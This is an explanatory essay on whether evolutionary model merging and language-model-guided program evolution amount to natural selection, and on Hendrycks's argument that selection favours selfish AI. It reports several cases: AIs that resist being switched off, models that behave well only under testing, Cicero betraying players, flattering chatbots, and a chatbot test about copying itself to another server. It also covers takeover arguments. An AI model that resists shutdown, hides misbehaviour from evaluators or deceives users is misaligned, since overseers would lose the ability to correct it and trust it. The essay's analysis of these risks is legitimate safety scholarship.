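# Evolutionary model merging and language-model-guided program evolution: do they bring natural selection back into AI development?

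## Background: gradient descent, evolutionary algorithms and systems that combine them

Nearly all current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks. Developers train them by gradient descent, which computes how each adjustable number in the network affects its error and shifts all of those numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An evolutionary algorithm keeps several candidates, makes altered copies, scores them and keeps the better ones. Some AI systems now use both methods. Gradient descent trains the components, and an evolutionary algorithm then selects among combinations of them, or among programs that one of those components writes. The best-known examples come from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which makes new language models out of existing ones, and from Google DeepMind, whose systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve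 evolve computer programs. All such systems can be called "hybrid selection processes".

### Gradient descent on a single weight

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is stored as a number. The weights determine what the network does with any given input, and a large language model has billions of them. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

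An example with one weight shows how the adjustment works. A model predicts the price of a taxi ride by multiplying the distance by a weight w. Its only training example is a 2-kilometre ride that cost 6 dollars, so the right weight is 3. If training starts at w = 0.5, the model predicts 1 dollar, which is 5 dollars too low, and the squared error is 25.

For any w the error is (2w − 6)², and calculus gives the slope of that curve as 8w − 24. The slope is the gradient. At w = 0.5 it equals −20, so a tiny increase in w lowers the error by about twenty times that amount, and w should go up. The update multiplies the gradient by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result:

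new w = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−20) = 1.5

The error falls from 25 to 9. At the new position the gradient is −12, so the next update moves w to 2.1 (error 3.24), and the one after that moves it to 2.46 (error about 1.17). After ten updates in total, w is roughly 2.985. The step size matters because a step of 0.25 would move w from 0.5 to 5.5, where the error is again 25, and the next update would move it back to 0.5.

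Real training does this for every weight at once, each with its own slope. Google's *Linear regression*, a teaching page, gives a small example with two adjustable numbers, fitting a line to the fuel economy of seven cars. Both numbers start at zero, and five updates cut the average squared error from 303.71 to 42.17. Over those updates, the number that multiplies the car's heaviness rises from 0 to 3.40. Its best value is negative, because heavier cars get fewer miles per gallon, so it will have to come back down later. This can happen because gradient descent uses only the slope at the model's current values, and following that slope may not lead straight to the best ones.

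### The same problem with a population of five

An evolutionary algorithm can find the taxi weight without computing any slope. It starts with five guesses, called the population, scores each by its error, and removes the worst three. It then replaces them with copies of the remaining two, adds a little random noise to each copy, and repeats the process. The noise values used for the table below are illustrative; a real run draws them at random, and they are usually less favorable.

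| Round | Candidate weights, with their errors | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 (25), 1.0 (16), 1.9 (4.84), 4.2 (5.76), 5.0 (16) | 1.9 and 4.2 |
| After one round of copying | 1.9 (4.84), 4.2 (5.76), 2.5 (1.00), 1.6 (7.84), 3.7 (1.96) | 2.5 and 3.7 |
| After two rounds | 2.5 (1.00), 3.7 (1.96), 2.9 (0.04), 2.0 (4.00), 3.9 (3.24) | 2.9 and 2.5 |

The best candidate, 2.9, is a noisy copy of 2.5, which was a noisy copy of 1.9. By the last row, both survivors descend from 1.9, and the line that began with 4.2 has died out. The guess of 0.5, from which gradient descent reached the answer, was removed in the first round and left no descendants. This removal is called culling, and the score that determines which candidates are removed is the fitness criterion.

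Most evolutionary algorithms elaborate on this loop. In *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution*, Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025) describe several ways of choosing parents, as well as crossover, which builds one offspring from pieces of two parents. They explain that the main attraction of evolutionary algorithms is that they need only some way of telling better candidates from worse ones, whereas backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients, needs a clearly defined error function. Evolutionary algorithms can therefore be used on problems that have no gradient to follow, such as choosing the layout of a network or rewriting code.

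Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient when there are many numbers to set. A random change to a single weight goes in the better direction half the time, but a random change to a billion weights is almost always nearly at right angles to the useful direction and achieves very little. CMA-ES, a popular evolutionary algorithm, adjusts how widely and in which directions it scatters each new generation. Risi and colleagues recommend it for problems with fewer than a thousand numbers and find it still usable at around ten thousand.

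*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies another variant to language models with billions of weights, adding noise directly to the weights, and performs well across several benchmarks. Such methods fall between gradient descent and other evolutionary algorithms. They typically score a batch of noisy copies of a single parent, then move the parent by a weighted average of the noise, which in theory estimates the gradient by trial. But according to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), the batches look far too small for an accurate estimate at this scale. Its experiments trained two language models, each with 7 billion weights, on number puzzles, and also trained a small image classifier. For nearly all of training, the altered copies performed worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. The paper concludes that for large language models the method works by finding good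 candidates among the copies and moving towards them, as other evolutionary methods do.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Whether a process deserves the name of natural selection is a question that biologists have tried to settle with short lists of conditions. The most cited list comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, which in plain words are:

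- **Variation.** The members of a population differ from one another.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members.
- **Differential reproduction.** Some members leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

This wording is closer to Lewontin's 1978 restatement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents alongside the original. The 1970 version required reproductive success to be heritable, which is more than evolution needs. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a simple counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall parents have more children than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if its tall and short members then reproduce equally. Philosophers have found trickier counterexamples to both versions, and Price's equation offers a mathematical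 treatment. Even so, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) reports that researchers still generally accept Lewontin's recipe as a reasonable summary.

Nothing in the list requires genes or life. Lewontin stressed that he had specified no particular mechanism of inheritance, and his examples included molecules in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that slows copying, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes.

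The taxi population meets all three conditions. Its members differ, each copy is close to its parent, and the search copies the candidates with smaller errors. Culling alone would not have been enough. Removing the three worst guesses at the start improves the average score, but without copying, the search could never produce anything better than 1.9. Godfrey-Smith discusses the equivalent case in biology, a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and no individual reproduces. He largely agrees with those who regard this as only part of natural selection.

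Gradient descent on the taxi weight uses only one model, so there is no population whose members could differ or replace one another. The new value, 1.5, comes from 0.5 and loosely resembles it, but the update overwrites the old value. Each version has exactly one successor, so none can leave more descendants than another. The error guides the change directly through its slope, whereas in the population it only determines which candidates remain to be copied.

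### Two kinds of hybrid

One kind of hybrid applies selection to combinations of trained models. Model merging makes a new model from the weights or layers of existing ones without further gradient training. Hobbyists had been doing this by intuition before Sakana AI (2024) automated the search. Its first experiment combined a Japanese language model with two models specialised in mathematics. The algorithm evolves merge recipes, which are lists of numbers that set how much of each parent model goes into each part of the merged one. It tests the merged models on mathematics problems in Japanese and uses the recipes that score best to produce the next generation, for more than a hundred generations. Recipes can also specify a route through the layers of several models, in which case the search leaves the parents' weights unchanged, according to the company's technical paper, *Evolutionary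 Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). A recipe contains few enough numbers for an evolutionary algorithm to handle easily, even when the models have billions of weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evolutionary algorithms as the dominant way to search for recipes, but reports that Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method of choosing which setting to try next, does about as well with fewer trials when only the mixing proportions need to be chosen.

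The other kind applies selection to programs written by a trained language model. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's Gemini models receive a prompt containing earlier programs and propose new ones. Automated evaluators run and score each proposal. A database stores the results and determines which programs go into later prompts, so it is the archive of possible parents. Gemini is the mutation operator, which turns a parent into an altered offspring, as random noise did in the taxi example. Its changes are much less random than noise, but Godfrey-Smith holds that Darwinian evolution can run on directed variation, even when it is directed towards what is useful, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. Changes can also accumulate along a line of descent. For example, AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to reach one of its procedures for finding faster ways to multiply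 matrices. The search changes the programs but not Gemini's weights.

Both kinds of system start with models already trained by gradient descent. Sakana AI merged Japanese and mathematical models trained this way, and Gemini learned to write code this way. The evolutionary algorithm then varies, copies and discards either programs or recipes for merging models.

Interest in these systems outside engineering comes largely from an analogy with animals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI and will tend to favour selfish systems. A common objection is that developers train AI by gradient descent, which looks more like learning within a lifetime than like selection, a comparison CuriousApe11 (2023) suggested in the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Expecting AI to be selfish because evolved animals so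 often are requires a selection process somewhere in AI development. The hybrids appear to supply one, with populations, parents and culling. But engineers choose the score, and the things that reproduce are recipes and programs, so it is an open question whether the hybrids weaken the objection. The answer affects how much we can infer about future AI from animal behaviour, and whether developers who adopt these methods take on a risk that ordinary training does not carry.

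## Theory: the argument that selection makes AI selfish, and the objection that training is not selection

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the AIs that gain the most influence will tend to be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

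### AI development and Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because he expects there to be many of them. Users adapt a general model to their own needs, and armies and corporations want different things from it. He considers heredity, which he calls retention, easy to satisfy because developers copy models, modify earlier versions and train new models to imitate old ones. He argues that even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked before. In his account, differential reproduction occurs because people copy the AIs that are more accurate or cheaper and stop using the rest.

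Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator showed simple pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and users moved to the browsers they preferred. Internet Explorer lost its users even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Programmers wrote each version deliberately, without running an evolutionary algorithm, and selection took place among the finished products. Hendrycks expects the same among AIs, so his first premise does not depend on how a developer trains any single model.

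He defines heredity loosely. Citing Price's equation, he requires only that successive versions resemble each other, not that one copies another. He lists car designs, political parties and musical genres as things that also evolve by this standard. He therefore considers selection among AIs practically certain and asks only how strong it will be. He argues that it will be strong if AIs change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense economic or international competition. Lewontin's list of conditions does not measure the strength of selection, which is one reason to want finer tools, such as Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces".

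### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or code, at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would leave fewer copies than a gene for killing rivals' cubs, so it would die out.

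Hendrycks expects similar pressures on AI. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and will lose to it wherever undetected lawbreaking is an advantage. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally useful assistants each run in 1,000 offices, and that offices remove 20% of the first kind every year but only 10% of the second, because the second is tied into their payroll systems. After ten years, about 107 of the first and 349 of the second remain. If new offices copy existing ones, about three quarters of them will install the assistant that is harder to remove, although neither assistant ever had a goal of surviving. In the extreme case, Hendrycks suggests, AIs that can edit their own code might come to value only survival and spread, because any that valued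 something else would lose to them.

The definition of selfishness is broad enough to include an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless, even if the AI does not know what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a power loom that put weavers out of work would also qualify. The more serious prediction is that agents will secure their own continuation, resources or copies at the expense of their users or the agents they work with. Unlike the automation examples, the lions and the assistant that is hard to remove illustrate this narrower prediction.

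### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect humans

Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that most would lead AIs to cooperate with one another rather than with people.

Hamilton's rule, which summarises kin selection, says that a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so the gene spreads if helping benefits the sibling more than twice as much as it costs the helper. Between an AI and a human r is effectively zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough for kin selection to favour helping. Hendrycks points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to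 AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Two AIs with the same code are extremely close relatives, so kin selection would favour AIs that put other AIs first.

Reciprocity can make helping worthwhile even between non-relatives. Helping leaves the helper better off if w × b > c, where b is now the benefit of having the favour returned and w is the chance of meeting again. Third parties may also return the favour if the helper has a good reputation. Hendrycks accepts that this could sustain cooperation while AIs are about as capable as people. Once AIs are far more capable, he argues, humans will have little to offer them and b will shrink towards zero. He compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens. For now b is large because people own the computers and decide which models run on them, so the argument depends on humans losing that position.

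He is no more confident in group selection. Groups of cooperators may outcompete groups of cheats, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans who slow it down. Animals that cooperate within a group, such as chimpanzees, can also be vicious to outsiders. He thinks it reckless to count on more intelligent AIs reasoning their way to kindness, which would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He places more hope in well-designed training objectives, artificial consciences and coalitions of AIs that restrain selfish ones, though he expects competition to put pressure on all three.

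### Would AI teams have the faults of human teams?

The same reasoning applies inside a team. Human teams suffer from rivalry and their members tend to overrate themselves, which Hendrycks traces in part to evolution. He follows the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, and cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. He also notes that departments in a company often look after themselves at the company's expense, and thinks AI agents given parts of a larger task might do the same.

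Whether AIs trained in competition would have these faults depends on whether individuals or teams compete, and on what the competition rewards. If five agents write a program together and an evolutionary algorithm copies whichever seems to have contributed most, an agent that takes credit for the others' work will be copied more often. If the algorithm instead copies or discards whole teams according to how well their programs run, credit-taking that slows a team down will tend to disappear. Relatedness also matters. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but it protects relatives that carry the same genes. By that logic, a team of copies of one model should have little reason for internal rivalry, though it might still act together against its users.

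Two other causes could produce the same faults without any evolution among AIs. Language models learn from text by people who compete and boast, and may imitate them. Ordinary training can also reward betrayal directly. Researchers used gradient descent to train the networks of Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which betrayal helps players win. According to Hendrycks, Cicero would cooperate with a human player and then turn on them. Selfish behaviour in an AI team is therefore not by itself evidence of natural selection.

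### Four claims against the argument

The objection that AI training is not selection combines four claims, which different people have made for different purposes:

1. Gradient descent has no population, parentage or death.
2. Its changes are directed, not random.
3. Developers choose what it rewards.
4. Nothing in training rewards a model for its own survival or copying.

The fullest version of claim 1 is in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, was writing about the "sharp left turn" rather than selfishness. The term refers to a hypothetical moment when AI abilities suddenly outrun the methods for controlling them, and people who expect one often point to the sudden rise of human civilisation. Pope attributes that rise to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year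 generation. Death then erases what it learned, and selection makes one small change to the genes. Once culture let people pass on some of their learning, progress became vastly faster. In AI development, the equivalent would be to create learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, make one adjustment to the design and delete the learners. Pope argues that developers don't do this, and that they get better results by using their computing budget to train one large model.

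This describes how developers worked in 2023, and it could become false if practice changes. Pope already allowed for some trial and error, since developers use small models to choose the settings for a large one. Hybrids go further, because they use whole populations and cull them repeatedly. But a merged model inherits what its parents learned, so even here learning isn't wasted in the way that Pope thinks caused the human jump.

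Claim 2, that the changes are directed, depends on the difference between white-box and black-box optimisation. White-box methods, such as gradient descent, use a system's inner workings, while black-box methods use only its behaviour. In a comment defending *AI Is Easy to Control*, an essay he wrote with Nora Belrose, Pope argues that white-box methods give better control even to someone who doesn't know how the system works inside. Belrose, in a comment under the post *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, adds that their arguments cover a wide range of AI designs, as long as developers use some kind of white-box optimisation to align them. That condition matters for hybrids because an evolutionary search over merge recipes uses only scores. The search therefore adds a black-box stage to white-box training, and Pope and Belrose's reassurance does not automatically extend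 to that stage.

A January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong develops claim 3, the developers' choice of reward, by comparing training to selective breeding. Developers choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour that earns a reward, just as breeders decide which dogs have puppies and shape the conditions they live in. Over some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have acquired smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a gentler puppy to turn up by chance, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every example. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers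 Boudry and Friederich, makes a related comparison with domestication.

Controlling the reward protects people only if they choose the reward well. One example in the essay is chatbots that humour a user's delusions because their training also rewarded them for being enjoyable to talk to. A superintelligent dog would probably not be safe either, according to the essay, since it might replace its owners with better ones.

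The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made claim 4 in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals evolved a survival instinct, which led to an impulse to dominate others. AI never had to evolve, so in their view it has no such instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) restates the point using HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that begs an astronaut not to switch it off.

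The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton disagrees. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Hinton had earlier cited a test of a chatbot as a sign that AIs want to survive. In that test, the chatbot was instructed to pursue its goal at all costs and told how it might copy itself to another server, so the result is weak evidence of a spontaneous drive. Hinton's argument does not depend on the test, and it does not involve selection. If he is right, claim 4 could be true of training without being very reassuring, but that would not show that AI evolves.

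### Selection outside the training run

Hendrycks could accept all four claims about a single training run, because his argument concerns what happens between runs, when companies decide which models to copy, sell and improve. If a company makes its model less selfish and performance drops as a result, it may lose customers to a company that leaves its model as it was, and the more selfish design then spreads. Developers choose the reward, but competition limits their choices. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes a similar reply to Pope and Belrose: even if making AI controllable is technically easy, competition and coordination problems are still good reasons to worry about an AI takeover.

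Hendrycks drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He argues that when a person selects an AI to make it more competitive, this can easily be interpreted as natural selection, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Dropping the distinction is reasonable for the mathematics, since the same equations describe wolves selected by cold winters and dogs selected by breeders. It is less reasonable for predicting character, because the equations alone cannot be used to predict whether the survivors will be fierce or gentle. That depends on the fitness criterion, the subject of claim 3.

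His better reply is that developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests but not on the road. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that societies have punished bullies for thousands of generations without eliminating the tendency to bully, because potential bullies restrain themselves when they expect punishment. Similarly, removing AIs that misbehave in tests would leave those that misbehave only elsewhere. This problem affects any method that judges a model by its behaviour, including gradient descent, so it is a reason to distrust claim 3 but not a danger specific to selection.

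A more radical reply is that nobody can opt out of evolution. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that programmers mistake evolution for a slow algorithm that gradient descent can replace. On its account, code whose effects help keep it in existence will become more common in the physical world, whatever method produced it. Gradient descent then speeds evolution up rather than replacing it, because its directed changes give selection better variants than random mutations. The principle is hard to dispute but close to a truism, and it predicts little unless one knows what keeps code in existence, which at present is mostly whether people find it useful.

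In a reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised him in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Pope complains that people try to rescue the comparison between training and evolution by putting programmers, instead of gradient descent, in the role of evolution. He argues that the causes that lead programmers to pick a method are very different from those at work in evolution, so the outcome of one is no guide to the other. If he is right, people who worry about selection between companies should study companies and markets. They could still find that competition favours deceptive AI, or AI that is hard to remove, but the behaviour of lions would not be evidence for it.

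### Why the differences may not be reassuring

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think that gradient descent and natural selection differ deeply, but they don't find the difference reassuring. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, stresses how much information each process can store. The instructions for building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a change to each of a model's billions or trillions of numbers for every batch of text.

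Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the small size of the genome helped make people honest and friendly. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes for real friendship were a simple way to look like one. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. A neural network can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so gradient descent can produce a model that imitates friendly speech without being friendly. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk. On this view, even if training without natural selection avoids making AI selfish, it lacks one of the causes of human kindness.

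The selective-breeding essay starts from much the same fact but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Breeders cannot put a concept such as human welfare into a dog's genome, but gradient descent can give a model that concept, and further training can link it to the model's motives. The two sides disagree about how far that link holds in situations unlike those in training, and the essay accepts that making it hold everywhere is difficult. Hybrids combine the two kinds of storage. A merge recipe is even shorter than a genome, but the weights it mixes already contain whatever gradient descent put there.

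### A different argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw another argument from evolution, which differs from Hendrycks's. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and hardly anyone makes copying their genes a goal. They argue by analogy that a developer who trains an AI towards some goal should not expect the AI to adopt it. Hendrycks is concerned instead with selection spreading whatever behaviour leaves more copies. In an appendix he separates his view from accounts in which the danger comes from unreliable training, because he expects trouble from many competing AIs even if none of them intends any harm.

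Pope replies that each person learns throughout life, so evolution did not train humans in one environment and then release them into another. A modern person is a fresh training run on new data and should be expected to behave differently. Mowshowitz finds this no more comforting, because if everything depends on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details should worry about the result. He adds that people would have taken it as good news about AI if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, so the actual outcome must count as evidence too. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's history. Animals already passed on learning through imitation and parental teaching, so it is unclear that the ability to pass on learning caused the human jump in capability. Kulveit also notes that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly in line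 with reproduction, and concludes that nobody understands the human case well enough to draw firm conclusions about AI from it.

Hybrids bear less on this dispute than on Hendrycks's argument, which depends on whether selection takes place. A developer who trains a single network, with no population and no culling, still has to ask whether it has adopted what its training rewarded as a goal. Merging it with another model may change the answer, but evolving a thousand merge recipes does not reveal what goals any of the resulting models has.

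## Theory: how to tell whether a process is natural selection

Lewontin's conditions are a yes-or-no test, which is too coarse for hybrid processes. For finer distinctions, we can use Price's equation, which splits a change in a population into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else, and Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which grade how closely a population resembles textbook cases of evolution.

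### Price's equation

George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, published his equation in 1970. It compares a population of parents with their offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the value of some trait in one parent, and z̄ is its average over all parents. Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring.
- w is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
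- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w × z, minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between one parent's offspring and that parent.
- E is the average over all parents, so E(wΔz) counts each parent's Δz once for every offspring.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

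Suppose a developer has four models that hide their mistakes in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of tests. The developer scores them on something else, such as coding, deletes the first two and makes two copies of each of the others. Honesty training then lowers each copy's rate by 5 percentage points.

| Model | z | w | w × z | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
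| D | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The covariance is 0.35 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.10, so selection adds 0.10. Transmission subtracts 0.05, and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Averaging the four copies' rates (0.25, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.35) also gives 0.30. The population has become less honest although every copy is more honest than its parent. If the training had lowered each rate by 0.15, the mean would have fallen to 0.20, even though selection would still have added 0.10.

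The equation is an algebraic identity, so it cannot predict the next generation. Some critics therefore consider it empty and compare it to the footballers' joke that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is what a child learning football needs to know. In his view, the equation's main use is to define selection in a way that applies to anything with parents and offspring.

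That definition matters because a trend alone doesn't show that selection caused it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five singers of the previous generation. In the first, simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but forgetting had a larger effect on the songs than this preference did. Songs became simpler along almost the same curve in all three populations, although selection caused the change in the first, was absent from the second and opposed the change in the third.

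A series of chatbots that becomes more flattering with each release could have any of these histories. Telling them apart requires knowing which version came from which and how many successors each had. An evolutionary algorithm can log this as it runs, but the record is incomplete for models that companies copy and adapt from one another.

### Gradient descent in Price's terms

When gradient descent moves the taxi weight from 0.5 to 1.5, one parent has one successor. The selection term is a covariance across models, so with a single model it is zero, and the whole change of 1.0 is transmission. The same would be true of a hundred taxi models trained side by side, as long as each had exactly one successor. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* describes such change as transformational, meaning that every member undergoes the same gradual change, and contrasts it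 with variational change.

The population of five taxi weights has both terms. With error as the trait and each survivor counted as one of its own offspring, the average error falls from 13.52 to 4.28 in the first round, a drop of 9.24. Selection accounts for 8.31 of that and transmission for 0.93. Random noise would usually make the copies worse, but the values used in this illustration happened to improve them. A hybrid can also have both terms, and its transmission term may be large if gradient descent retrains the offspring or a language model writes them.

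Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, distinguishes gradient descent from selection less sharply. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example with four models, the variance is 0.0125 and the slope is 8, which gives 0.10 again. As the members of a population become more alike, the variance shrinks towards zero, and the slope across the population approaches the slope at a single point, which is the gradient. Replacing the variance with another quantity, such as a fixed step size, then gives gradient descent. Frank therefore treats the gradient as the counterpart of selection, whereas counting parents and offspring puts the gradient's effect in the transmission term.

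Frank's result explains why both processes improve things by following a slope, but a lone model still isn't a population. Gardner notes that a covariance counts as selection only if one of its two quantities measures how much a lineage's share of the population has grown. A lone model's share is 100% both before and after an update, so the update isn't selection by this criterion.

It is also doubtful that a gradient update produces offspring. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from a three-part test for reproduction: a new individual appears, particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is the same kind of thing as they are. The first part separates reproduction from growth, and a network whose weights have shifted slightly looks more like the same individual after some growth than a new one. Copying a saved model and training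 the two copies differently passes the test more easily.

Individuals can be hard to count in biology too. Hundreds of quaking aspen trunks can share one root system, and many biologists count them as a single individual. The same problem arises when a company runs identical weights on ten thousand machines, and the value of w depends on whether the copies count as one individual or ten thousand.

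### How little Lewontin's conditions guarantee

A population can meet all three conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Among twelve individuals, the richer ones have more offspring, and a parent's wealth predicts its offspring's wealth fairly well (the heritability is 0.74). But some offspring are poorer than their parents, and the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last. In Price's equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term.

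A trait can also spread without selection acting on it. A merged model may do well on a short exam because it guesses a few answers correctly, and its other traits then spread by accident. Or a trait may spread because it accompanies a useful one. In the example with four models, hiding mistakes might not improve a coding score, yet the better coders might happen to hide more of them. Price's equation gives a positive covariance in all these cases. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that natural selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait help to cause differences in reproduction.

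Traits that spread by accompanying other traits matter to anyone worried about selfish AI, because a developer could breed a bad disposition without ever rewarding it. But good dispositions could spread the same way, and Lewontin's list doesn't indicate which to expect.

*The Selfish Machine* argues that Hendrycks's case depends on overlooking this gap. His premise uses the minimal definition of natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness assumes blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criterion.

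### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith places populations in a space with several dimensions instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, occupy one region. Marginal cases, in which something like selection happens but achieves little, lie towards the edges. O'Connor (2012) and Burian (2010) explain the dimensions in reviews that share the book's title. In another set of reviews (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what goes wrong when a population scores low on some of these dimensions.

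| Dimension | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than they accumulate |
| Abundance of variation | Members differ in many ways | Selection has little to work on |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | A small change in design makes a small difference to success | The population gets stuck on poor designs |
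| Dependence on intrinsic features | Success comes from a member's own qualities | Success is mostly luck, as when lightning kills one of two twins |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only some parts reproduce, such as egg and sperm cells or a queen | Every part can leave descendants, so the parts may compete |

The size of the variations matters as well as their number. *The Selfish Machine* points out that paradigm cases of evolution move mostly by small changes, while engineers often replace a whole design at once. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) also treats competition to reproduce as a core feature of paradigm cases. Candidates in an evolutionary algorithm compete in this way if the archive has a fixed size, because each new candidate then displaces another. They compete less if the archive keeps every candidate.

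AI development also differs from paradigm cases of natural selection in its lines of descent. In paradigm cases each individual inherits from one or two parents, while AI developers borrow from many sources at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix. But each of Nettle's singers had five teachers, and Price's equation still separated selection from forgetting. Mixed parentage therefore makes a population a less typical case, but selection in it can still be measured.

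Populations can also move through the space. The cells in an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another. They now compete much less, because only egg and sperm cells contribute to the next generation, and a cell joins the line that produces them because of its position in the body rather than its own merits. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing", and cancer partially reverses it. Copying or discarding whole teams of AI agents should similarly de-Darwinize the agents inside them.

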